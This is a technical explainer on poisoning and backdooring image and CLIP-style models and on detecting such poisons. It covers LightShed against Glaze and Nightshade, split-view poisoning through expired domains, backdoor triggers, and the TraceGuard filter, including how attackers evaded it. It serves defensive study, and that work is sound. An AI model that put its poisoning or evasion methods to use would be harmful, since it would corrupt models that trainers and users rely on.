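H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

A completely blank output has an entropy of 0. If half of its pixels are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, the entropy is 1.5. Martin and colleagues used LightShed with its default threshold of about 0.07. An output in which 99% of the pixels share one value and 1% share another has an entropy of 0.08, so LightShed flags a picture unless the output is almost blank.

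Martin and colleagues describe LightShed as relying on the *low* entropy of these perturbations, meaning that a perturbation is more regular than the picture that contains it. This regularity lets a network learn the perturbation. The description is consistent with the third step because the reconstruction still has more entropy than a blank output.

In the projection example, detection was easy for someone who had the attacker's exact pattern. A trainer does not have it here, because Glaze and Nightshade compute a new perturbation for each picture. But Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that "it's still the same process that is applied", and LightShed learns the traces this process leaves. Ker's point about secret keys also applies, because very little is secret about a public program run at its default settings.

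Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and correctly passed 100% of clean ones. A detection rate of 99.98% means at least one miss, so the test must have included roughly 4,000 altered pictures or more. If it also included 4,000 clean pictures, for example, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, or 75,000 pictures in a clean collection of 100 million. Even so, LightShed did much better than filters that caught less than half of the poisons and wrongly flagged one clean picture in ten.

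Foerster and colleagues found that a single LightShed model could recognise pictures altered by several programs, including Glaze. According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed also reconstructs perturbations well when someone has combined two programs or moderately processed the picture afterwards. However, the 99.98% figure applies only to Nightshade, and a program that alters pictures in a completely new way might leave traces that LightShed has never learned.

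### What the perturbations look like

In December 2025, Martin and colleagues studied how LightShed distinguishes altered pictures from clean ones. They took nine pictures in different styles and made three altered versions of each: one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They plotted the features that LightShed computed for all 36 pictures, including the originals.

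The versions of each picture lay close together, whatever program had altered them, so the picture's content made more difference than the perturbation did, even in a network trained to find perturbations. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were in slightly different places, and the other two overlapped. Nine pictures are too few to establish a general pattern, but the plot shows why a detector that looks only for large groups could fail here. LightShed's strongest responses came from the second and third layers of its encoder, and the fourth and fifth responded much less.

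Martin and colleagues conclude that the perturbations follow the content of the picture instead of covering it with random noise. Their better evidence comes from splitting pictures into wave patterns of different widths and directions. In a rendering of a hand, Glaze mainly changed patterns running in the same directions as the shading, and the researchers saw similar alignment in other pictures. Their results for width are less consistent. For the same drawing of a cube, Glaze weakened the broadest patterns in one analysis but strengthened them in another.

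Another of their tests does not support the conclusion. They blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the altered picture. Blacking out a patch with a brightness of 200 changes each of its pixels by 200 levels, far more than a faint perturbation does. The map therefore mostly shows where the picture is bright, and altering the picture with random noise would give nearly the same map. On the cube, Glaze and Nightshade did give almost identical maps, with the highest values on the lit faces.

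### Does LightShed flag ordinary noise?

Martin and colleagues also tested LightShed on artificial noise, which helps show whether it can tell a perturbation from natural variation. They overlaid six kinds of noise on one clean picture, applying each kind through six masks, such as a gradient or a cloud pattern, at eight strengths. This made 288 overlays, 48 per kind.

| Noise | Overlays flagged | Average entropy of the reconstruction |
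|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian noise | 77.1% (37 of 48) | 2.418 |
| Gaussian noise enlarged twofold | 41.7% (20 of 48) | 0.164 |
| Gaussian noise enlarged fourfold | 0% (0 of 48) | 0.002 |
| Taken from Glaze | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 0.908 |
| Taken from Nightshade | 93.8% (45 of 48) | 1.271 |
| Taken from Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% (48 of 48) | 2.460 |

Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Enlarging the noise turns the single-pixel specks into wider blotches. Martin and colleagues attribute LightShed's failure to flag the enlarged noise to its training on Glaze and Nightshade perturbations, which the blotches don't resemble. This explanation is incomplete, because LightShed flagged plain Gaussian noise, which neither program produces, more often than the noise taken from Glaze. LightShed may partly be responding to any fine grain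 that changes from one pixel to the next.

If so, LightShed could wrongly flag grainy photographs. The overlays do not show whether it does, because all of them used the same picture and none used camera noise. Shot noise starts out as fine-grained as the Gaussian noise that LightShed usually flagged, but demosaicing makes it coarser, which may help LightShed ignore it. Shrinking the photograph can make the noise finer again. LightShed's perfect score on clean pictures is good evidence that it handles noisy phone photographs correctly only if the test included enough of them.

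The 50% figure for Glaze and the 93.8% figure for Nightshade appear to come from overlays, although Martin and colleagues present them as results for pictures that the programs had altered. Nine altered pictures could not produce either percentage, while 24 and 45 of 48 overlays would produce both. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the Glaze-derived noise as detected in nearly all cases, which contradicts the table.

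The masks also weakened the perturbations or removed parts of them. At the lowest strength, LightShed flagged 30.6% of overlays of all kinds, compared with 72.2% at medium strengths. LightShed may have missed half of the Glaze overlays only because too little of the perturbation was left. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the tests by Foerster and colleagues, who used complete perturbations on many pictures.

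At the two highest strengths, the share flagged fell slightly, to 66.7%. Martin and colleagues suggest that very strong noise starts to resemble the texture of an artwork. That may be true, but the difference is only two overlays out of 36.

Artists who run both Glaze and Nightshade for better protection may make their pictures easier to detect. In a test using a single base picture, LightShed flagged every overlay made with the combined noise, and its reconstructions had the highest average entropy.

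### The replies from the programs' developers

*Nightshade*, written before LightShed existed, argues that an efficient detector would still help artists, because a trainer who discards the flagged pictures is no longer training on the artists' work. Nightshade would then act as a "do-not-train" label that trainers have a reason to respect. This argument fails if the trainer uses LightShed's fourth step, which subtracts the perturbation and makes the picture usable again.

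An earlier attack, *noisy upscaling*, adds a lot of random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to fill in the damaged pixels. In a reply, Glaze's developers confirmed that it removed much of the protection from version 1 of Glaze and some from version 2. They defended this imperfect protection by pointing out that the attack also destroys the artist's own detail, especially in faces and textured work, although pictures with smooth, flat colours are more vulnerable. This argument may be weaker against LightShed, which subtracts an estimate of the perturbation instead of repainting the picture.

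Glaze's developers also disputed the view that imperfect protection is worse than none. Virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers eventually get past them. They expect artists to update Glaze and treat their pictures again as new attacks appear. Artists can do this for pictures on their own websites, but not for copies that someone has already collected.

Glaze's developers released version 2.1 with changes to resist noisy upscaling. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2, but the announcement mentions only support for newer graphics cards. Foerster and colleagues told the developers about the weaknesses they found. LightShed is available only to researchers, on request.

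More random perturbations might defeat LightShed, but Fast Company Middle East reports that they could also make the picture look worse to people. Foerster said that her team had considered how to make a much stronger kind of perturbation, but could not guarantee that it would survive other attacks. The results with enlarged noise suggest that coarser perturbations might also defeat LightShed. However, that noise consisted of random blotches, which do not alter a picture's style or concept, so the results do not show whether a coarse perturbation could pass LightShed and still protect an artwork.

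A trainer can also clean every image without first detecting which ones are altered. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues did this in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (February 2026), using ordinary image-editing models and prompts such as "Denoise this image".

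## Filtering image-text pairs collected from the web

Most of the group detectors described earlier need labels, and web images have only captions. But a caption is often detailed enough to check against the image. Many poisoned pairs fail that check, and so do a great many clean ones.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the best-known model that learns from such pairs. It consists of two networks. One converts a picture into a feature vector and the other converts a caption into a vector of the same length, so pictures and captions share one feature space. Training takes a batch of pairs and moves each picture's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. If s_jk is the similarity between picture j and caption k, the error for picture j is

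−log [exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk/τ)]

where a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.2. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction in brackets is about 0.93 and the error is small. If someone swaps the captions so that the dog's own caption has the similarity of 0.1 and another has the 0.8, the fraction falls to about 0.03, and training pushes hard to raise it. The same formula, with the roles reversed, compares each caption with all the pictures.

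The trained model can classify pictures without further training. It compares a picture's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest caption. This is called *zero-shot classification*, and most of the attacks on CLIP below aim to corrupt it.

Mismatched captions are a kind of natural variation that labelled collections mostly lack. Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a standard training set, has about 3.3 million pairs. Its captions come from alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image, and a program replaced names with general terms. For example, a picture of Justin Timberlake on stage got the caption "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) describes a sample of 4,000 captions, 90.3% of which were judged good by at least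 two of three raters. *BiCro* (2023) and *PCSR* (2025), which both propose ways to train on mismatched pairs, put the share of bad pairs at 3–20%. That is roughly 100,000 to 660,000 pairs, while an attacker may need to poison only a few hundred.

### How few pairs an attacker needs

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to poison contrastive image-text models. Their targeted attack pairs one picture with several different captions about something else, such as basketball. Training can bring a mismatched picture and caption together by moving the features of either one, and the attacker needs the picture's features to move. The attack uses different captions because moving the features of one picture is easier than moving those of all the captions.

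Three such pairs in CC3M made the model assign the attacker's label to the picture, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials. In a collection of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of CC3M, and gave them captions about the target. The trained model then assigned the attacker's label to pictures with the patch about half of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the training data.

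People who compile web collections often remove duplicate pictures. To avoid this, an attacker can add a little random noise so that the copies differ, and Carlini and Terzis found that the noise didn't weaken the targeted attack.

The backdoor leaves a clear trace in the trained model. Two images with the patch had a typical similarity of 0.78 in feature space, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

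### Replacing pictures after publication

An attacker also has to get the poisoned pairs into someone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is cheap. Large collections usually consist of web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy, so each trainer downloads the pictures again. If a website's domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The paper calls this *split-view poisoning*, because the trainer doesn't get the picture that the compilers saw.

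At 2023 prices, controlling the 0.01% of LAION-400M mentioned in the first section would have cost $60 a year, as would controlling 0.01% of COYO-700M, a collection of about 700 million pairs. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Someone who buys the domains can't change the captions, but can choose to replace pictures whose captions already mention the target. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making a model misclassify a chosen picture.

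They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, where the new owner answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M.

Dataset compilers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of every image, a short code computed from the file that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The trainer discards any image whose hash no longer matches. Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now publish these hashes.

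The hash check detects perturbations of any size, whatever their effect on the features, but it also rejects every picture that a website has resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would discard 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of which are probably harmless. A *perceptual hash*, which is meant to stay the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could perturb a poisoned picture until it produces the expected perceptual hash.

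Hashes also can't help with pictures that someone altered before the compilers first downloaded them, such as most Nightshade pictures.

### Scoring the match between picture and caption

Alignment filters, like the one that missed about half of the Nightshade pictures, usually rely on the *CLIP score*, the similarity a pretrained CLIP model assigns to a picture and its caption. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially, even when the attacker has replaced the captions with false ones, so no single threshold separates the two groups well.

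Their detector, CASCADE, uses mismatch only to find the most obvious poisons. A captioning model predicts from each picture what the features of a fitting caption would be, and CASCADE measures how much better or worse the actual caption fits. The pairs with the largest differences become a reference set of suspected poisons. CASCADE then compares every remaining doubtful caption with the captions in that set. If α is one minus a caption's average similarity to the set, the caption gets the value

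p = (1 + number of reference captions with an α at least as large) / (1 + size of the set)

A caption that is less typical of the reference set than 98 of its 99 captions gets p = 2/100. If the cut-off is 5%, CASCADE treats that pair as clean.

In theory, this rule lets through at most 5% of the poisons. The guarantee requires the reference set to resemble a random sample of the poisons. CASCADE fills the set with the most mismatched pairs, some of which may be clean, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

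In tests on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, a threshold that caught every poisoned pair also flagged 5.79% of the clean ones on average, so about 8% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. Finding such a threshold requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. Chen and colleagues consider attackers who write captions from templates, such as "An image of cat", so the poisoned captions are all alike. An attacker who used varied, natural captions would make the second stage much less useful.

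### Looking for isolated pictures

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ignore the match between picture and caption and measure how crowded a picture's surroundings are in feature space. The method has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect collection.
2. For each picture, draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs.
3. Find the picture's k nearest neighbours in the batch, with k = 16, and record the distance to the furthest of them. This is its k-distance.
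4. Compare that distance with the k-distances of the neighbours themselves.

The simplest version of the comparison averages the ratios:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where q is the picture and the sum runs over its neighbours o. A picture in a typical spot scores about 1. If its k-distance is 0.9 and its neighbours' are all 0.6, it scores 1.5. Another version raises each ratio to the power of the local number of dimensions, because the same difference in distance means a much larger difference in density when there are more dimensions. With five dimensions, the 1.5 becomes 7.6.

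Looking for isolated pictures works, even though a backdoor pulls the poisoned ones into a tight group, because each picture is compared only with others in a random batch. When 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains on average 0.2 of them, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are almost always clean pictures some distance away. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned pictures, and the method with k = 16 works much less well. Raising k to 256 helped a lot, presumably because the neighbours then have to include clean pictures again.

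With a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, a randomly chosen poisoned picture scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time for all ten attacks tested, and 99.86% of the time for the checkerboard patch. Even 99.86% is too low to single out the poisoned pictures. The test used the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download, 230 of them poisoned, so about 3,200 clean pictures scored higher than a typical poisoned one.

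They therefore removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and trained a new model on the rest. This reduced attack success to below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15% for the other two. The model's accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, perhaps because many of the removed pairs were useless. Some of the removed pictures, for example, contained only a notice that the image was no longer available.

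The detector was weaker with a vision transformer, the other type of image network Huang and colleagues tried. For a clean-label attack, it scored a poisoned image above a clean one only 71% of the time. They suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on what remains.

### The birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison. The highest-scoring images included many similar ones with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset, more than twice the number of poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack. Nobody seems to have planted them, and Huang and colleagues call them an unintentional backdoor.

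To test this, they reconstructed a trigger from the trained model. They searched for a pattern that, when pasted onto any picture, moves the picture's features towards those of the cake caption, with a penalty to keep the pattern small. Pasting this pattern onto ImageNet pictures fooled the model 92.38% of the time. A pattern reconstructed from a public model by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, succeeded 98.92% of the time.

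These rates are weaker evidence than they look because the search started from a real picture of one of the cakes, which at first covered the whole image. A model that has only learned to recognise birthday cakes would also respond to a picture of a cake pasted over something else. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice with a caption about a great white shark and got 45.37% and 13.09%, but those searches started from random values. Starting from a photograph of a shark would have been a fairer comparison.

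The OpenCLIP model was also trained on a different collection, CC12M. If CC12M doesn't contain the same cakes in similar numbers, the model's higher success rate suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the repeated pictures. Training one model with the 798 pairs and another without them would show whether it does.

The cakes are a problem for detectors whether or not they are a backdoor. They are hundreds of near-identical pictures with one caption, isolated in feature space, so a detector that looks for these properties cannot distinguish them from deliberate poisoning, even though nobody meant any harm. The tennis balls and deer antlers that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss pose the same problem.

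### What an attacker can't give up

An attacker can adjust each poisoned pair until its CLIP score or local density looks normal. *TraceGuard*, a filter published in September 2026, therefore uses collective influence, a signal chosen because an attacker can't remove it without ruining the attack. A few hundred poisoned pairs can change a model that trains on 100,000 only if they push its weights in much the same direction, as Nightshade's images do.

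They write an attack's effect as the poisoned share of the collection times the combined influence of the patterns shared by the poisoned pairs, plus a remainder. A pattern may be a trigger or a repeated association between two concepts. If the attack works and the remainder is small, at least one pattern must have a large influence. Halving the poisoned share roughly doubles the influence required. With more patterns, each one needs less influence, which can make the attack somewhat harder to detect.

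The trainer can't measure this influence directly without knowing which pairs are poisoned and how they affect the finished model. TraceGuard instead looks for likely side effects, such as recurring phrases, or a picture and caption that resemble different parts of the collection. TraceGuard acknowledges that its derivation doesn't guarantee these side effects will be visible, and treats their visibility as a prediction to test.

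### Six measurements

TraceGuard computes features with a public CLIP model, so the trainer doesn't have to train on the suspect data first. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar pictures and averages the similarity between their captions and the pair's own caption:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ e(y_i) · e(y_j)

Here e(y_i) is the feature vector of the pair's caption, scaled to length 1, k is 10, and the sum runs over the captions y_j of the ten most similar pictures. S is the pair's *image-to-text support*. If a photograph of a frog has the caption "a ripe banana on a leaf", the ten most similar pictures probably show frogs and have captions about frogs, so S is low. *Text-to-image support* instead compares the photograph with the pictures belonging to the ten captions most similar to its own.

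Two more measurements compare neighbours. The *support gap* is large when a pair closely resembles its neighbours in either picture or caption, but not both. *Neighbour disagreement* compares where two routes lead. One goes to pairs with similar pictures and then to pairs with captions like theirs, and the other takes the same steps in the opposite order. Both routes should lead to similar places for most clean pairs, but for the frog, one starts among frogs and the other among bananas.

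The last two concern the text. *Phrase frequency* is the share of the collection that contains the caption's most common phrase. *Erasure gain* is the largest rise in image-to-text support that TraceGuard can get by deleting one phrase from the caption. Deleting "a ripe banana" from the frog's caption would probably raise support considerably.

The comparison of weaker and stronger attacks mentioned earlier covered five attacks and kept the number of poisoned pairs the same. The measurements moved further from their clean values as the attacks got stronger. At a false positive rate of 5%, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poisons in the Shadowcast attack, and phrase frequency caught all of them in the Text-Guided Backdoor attack. The CLIP score caught at most 13% in any of the five. For the BadCLIP attack, the best single measurement caught only 28%.

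This only partly supports the argument. The weaker versions were mostly made by weakening the association that the attack was meant to teach, so its signs unsurprisingly faded too. An attacker would try to hide those signs without weakening the association.

### From rankings to removal

Since no single measurement works for every attack, TraceGuard combines its measurements into five rankings of the whole collection. Each pair's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of rankings in which it falls in the top 10%. A rare but harmless picture may come near the top of one ranking, while a poisoned pair should come near the top of several.

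TraceGuard then picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and decides how far down to cut. It tries fixed shares from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it takes the average count above the cut minus the average count below it, c, and chooses the cut with the largest value of

p(c − 2)

Suppose c is 3.7 for the top 5% of pairs, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%. The values are then 0.085, 0.12 and 0.06, so TraceGuard cuts at 10%. The trainer doesn't need to guess how many pairs are poisoned, but the procedure always removes some pairs, even when none are poisoned.

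The first cut is often poor, so TraceGuard looks for a better set. If many of the selected pairs contain a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it can select every pair with that phrase, including pairs below the cut. If the measurement behind a ranking drops sharply after a small group at the top, it can keep only that group. On the MP-Nav attack, this second stage raised the detection rate from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

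### Results on 19 attacks

The developers tested *TraceGuard* on 19 attack configurations, some against CLIP-style models and others against models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. The table gives detection and false positive rates, in per cent, for five of the attacks and the averages over all 19. VDC is a filter that uses vision-language models to check whether the text fits the picture.

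| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Local density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 97.4 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 31.0 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 100.0 / 4.5 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / 4.9 | 89.7 / 31.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| C² Attack | 1.1 / 5.1 | 18.3 / 25.2 | 4.4 / 4.7 | 99.6 / 4.0 |
| Shadowcast | 0.0 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 23.4 | 50.0 / 5.0 | 100.0 / 7.4 |
| MP-Nav | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 23.4 | 10.0 / 2.7 | 100.0 / 4.5 |
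| Average of 19 | 36.5 / 4.6 | 46.9 / 23.0 | 7.4 / 3.8 | 98.4 / 5.4 |

Filtering by CLIP score works well against the checkerboard patch attack, which uses false captions. It fails against Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which use plausible text, where it discarded about 5% of the clean pairs and none of the poisoned ones. Discarding pairs at random would have worked better.

The figures for local density are hard to reconcile with the tests by Huang and colleagues, in which their detector ranked the checkerboard poisons above nearly all clean pictures. Here it found an average of 4.8% of the poisons, no better than chance, and in three of the 19 tests it flagged nothing. The collections here were much smaller, usually 100,000 pairs or fewer for attacks on CLIP-style models, and the detector depends on a model that has learned the trigger well. That may explain part of the gap, and the low average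 is weak evidence against the method.

Training on the filtered data reduced attack success to 1% or less in 13 of the 19 configurations, although the ToxicTextCLIP attack succeeded as often as before. The choice of pairs mattered more than the number removed. Against BadCLIP++, attack success was 88.8% after removing pairs at random, compared with 4.2% after removing the same number with TraceGuard.

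Filtering 100,000 pairs took roughly half an hour to an hour. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, filtering LAION-400M would take around three months on the same hardware.

### The missed BadCLIP++ poisons

*BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a backdoor attack with a small trigger that resembles a QR code. It reports near-perfect success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, in tests that included 19 defences. TraceGuard found all of these poisons in the main comparison, but that result was fragile.

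In another experiment, TraceGuard's developers varied the share of poisoned pairs. At the four shares they tried between zero and 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the collection but caught no BadCLIP++ poisons. At 20%, it caught them all. The low share can't fully explain the misses, because only about 0.3% of the pairs were poisoned in the main comparison. This experiment used new samples of clean and poisoned pairs, so the result seems to depend heavily on which pairs are in the collection.

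TraceGuard's detection rate for BadCLIP++ also fell, from 100% to 1%, when it used a slightly different version of CLIP to compute the features. The search for a sharp drop seems critical too. Without it, BadCLIP++ succeeded 88.4% of the time after filtering, compared with 3.2% in the same experiment with the full method. A small change in the data or features may make the search miss the right group.

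TraceGuard also chooses only one set of pairs to remove, which is a weakness when several people have poisoned the same collection. When a collection contained both checkerboard and BadCLIP++ poisons, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.7% of the checkerboard ones. After the developers added two more attacks, it found at least 90% of the poisons from every attack except BadCLIP++, for which it found less than 1%.

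### Attackers who know about TraceGuard

If poisons need collective influence to work, hiding the signs of it should weaken the attack. The developers of TraceGuard tested this by modifying three of the attacks to evade it. They perturbed the poisoned images within a budget of 8 so that the images' neighbours agreed better with their captions. They also replaced the repeated target phrase with two, four or eight different wordings.

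TraceGuard still found every BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison when only the wordings were new. Combining four wordings with perturbed pictures cut the detection rate for BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate before any filtering from 87.4% to 8.1%.

Another test complicates what looks like good evidence for the argument. Perturbing only the images also cut BadCLIP++'s pre-filtering success rate, to 8.8%, but TraceGuard still caught 99.7% of the poisons, so the attack was weaker but still easy to detect. The perturbation may simply have damaged the trigger, in which case a more careful attacker might be able to hide the poisons and keep the trigger intact.

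Text-Guided Backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger, partly survived filtering when its text was worded in two ways instead of one. TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 12.7%. The attack with two wordings succeeded 33.9% of the time before filtering and 16.5% after it, compared with 26.5% and 1.6% for the original version. These averages come from only three training runs each, and the runs varied widely, so the apparent gain in strength before filtering may be chance. The fall in detection is much clearer.

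## False positives and the cost of removing clean images

Poisoned images are so rare in a web collection that a detector can do well in tests and still be wrong about nearly every image it flags. Its precision depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the share π of images that are poisoned. Out of N images, the detector flags πdN poisoned ones and (1 − π)fN clean ones, so

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

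Suppose that 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images is poisoned, and that a detector has the average rates *TraceGuard* reports for its filter, 98.4% detection and 5.4% false positives. It flags 39,360 of the 40,000 poisoned images and about 21.6 million clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 550 is poisoned (a precision of 0.18%). The other 640 poisoned images stay in the training set.

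A flag multiplies the odds that an image is poisoned by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (d/f), which is about 18 here. That is fairly strong evidence, but poisoned images are so rare that it only raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:549.

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector must flag no more clean images than poisoned ones, so its false positive rate can be at most πd/(1 − π), or just under 0.01%. Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 40,000 poisoned images but still flagged 5.4% of the clean ones would have a precision of 0.185% instead of 0.182%.

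The table shows the results for other false positive rates, with detection fixed at 98.4%. The last column is the number of clean images a trainer would need to test, without a false positive, to establish the rate.

| False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision | Clean test images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 21.6 million | 0.18% | 56 |
| 1% | 4.0 million | 1.0% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
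| 0.01% | 40,000 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 91% | 300,000 |

### The rule of three

The last column comes from the *rule of three*. If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent clean images is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. It falls to 5% when fn reaches about 3. A trainer who sees no false positives in n clean images can therefore be 95% confident that f is below 3/n.

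By this rule, LightShed, which detects Nightshade images, could have the false positive rate of 0.075% mentioned earlier. At that rate, the precision in the 400-million-image example would be only 12%. SCR raised no false alarms on 310 unpoisoned classes, but by the same rule it could still raise them in almost 1% of classes.

A detector also needs an actual false-positive rate well below 0.01% to have a good chance of passing the 30,000-image test. At 0.01%, it would pass without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and at 0.001% about 74% of the time. If it raises one false alarm, the trainer needs about 47,000 images to establish the same limit.

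Finding 30,000 images that are certainly clean is hard. If the trainer draws them from the suspect collection, about three will be poisoned. A detector that correctly flags those three will appear to have failed the test, because they will be counted as false positives.

The rule also requires the test images to be independent and to come from the same sources as the collection. Testing a detector on thirty thousand product photographs from one shop gives little information about how it handles holiday snapshots. A filter such as TraceGuard sets the amount to remove based on the whole collection, so the results for all the images in a test depend on that one setting. Testing it properly would take many separate collections.

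### TraceGuard on data without poison

TraceGuard's developers ran their filter on four collections to which they had added no poison. It removed 5% of CC3M, a set of web images with captions adapted from alt text. It removed 10% of the training images and 5% of the validation images in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. It removed 20% of the fourth collection, which combined equal numbers of images from these three sources and from CIRR, an image-retrieval set.

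In the mixed collection, TraceGuard removed 5.7% of the COCO validation images, 7.1% of the COCO training images, 25.8% of the CIRR images and 41.4% of the CC3M images. CC3M images were about eight times as likely to be removed in the mixture as on their own. The filter flags pairs that are unusual compared with the rest of the collection, and web captions may look unusual next to the carefully written ones in COCO.

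Agreement between several measurements does not rule out false positives, because clean image-caption pairs can be unusual in several ways. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of its six measurements, compared with 5% of all pairs.

Losing 5% of a web collection may not matter much in itself. People who compile such collections often discard most of what they find to train a better model. DataComp, a benchmark for filtering image-text pairs, kept only the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. How much false positives matter depends on which images the detector removes and whether removing them stops an attack.

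### When the missed poisons are enough

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack that poisons a CLIP model through optimised captions. On CC3M, its targeted poisoning succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method. TraceGuard caught 91% of these poisons in its main comparison but did not weaken the attack. To find out why, TraceGuard's developers trained models on five versions of one poisoned dataset.

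| Removed before training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard removes | 94.4% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| Only the poisons TraceGuard flagged | 79.0% |
| All poisons | 1.6% |

The detector found nine out of ten poisons, but removing them lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 points because the attack had many more poisons than it needed. Removing the rest as well lowered it by another 77 points.

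Removing clean pairs seems to have made the attack stronger. The attack's success rate was about 13 points higher when the developers removed random clean pairs than when they removed nothing. It was also about 13 points higher when they removed everything TraceGuard had flagged than when they removed only the poisons among those pairs. An effect this large is surprising, because removing around 5% of a collection barely changes the share of poison in it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly chance. But these results give no evidence that removing the 4% of clean pairs lost to false positives protected the model.

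The same experiment shows that a drop in accuracy after filtering is not always due to false positives. With the Shadowcast attack, a model trained on all the examples scored 90.2% on ordinary tasks. When the developers removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had found and kept every clean example, the score fell to 69.7%. The result was almost the same with the MP-Nav attack. The poisoned examples had plausible text, so they may have taught the model something that the ordinary tasks required.

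### Rare images

Some images matter far more to a model than others. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard datasets. For each training image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. They define how much a network *memorises* the label of image i as

Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

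A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because a network can learn to classify it from other photographs of bees. A score close to 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if it was trained on it. Such images are either unusual examples of their class or errors, such as mislabelled pictures.

About 32% of the images in ImageNet had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. These unusual, high-scoring images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

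Feldman and Zhang looked for test images that a network classified correctly mainly because of a particular training image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

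Near-duplicates inflate these figures somewhat. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always copies or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of those. But more than 80% of the influences found were weaker, and most of those pairs were different photographs of similar things.

These results are a problem for detectors that look for outliers. According to the theory that Feldman and Zhang tested, a network cannot distinguish a useful rare image from a useless outlier by statistics alone when the dataset contains only one example of its kind. A poisoned image can look the same as both. If a collection has only one photograph of a hairless cat, for example, a detector has no other hairless cats to compare it with.

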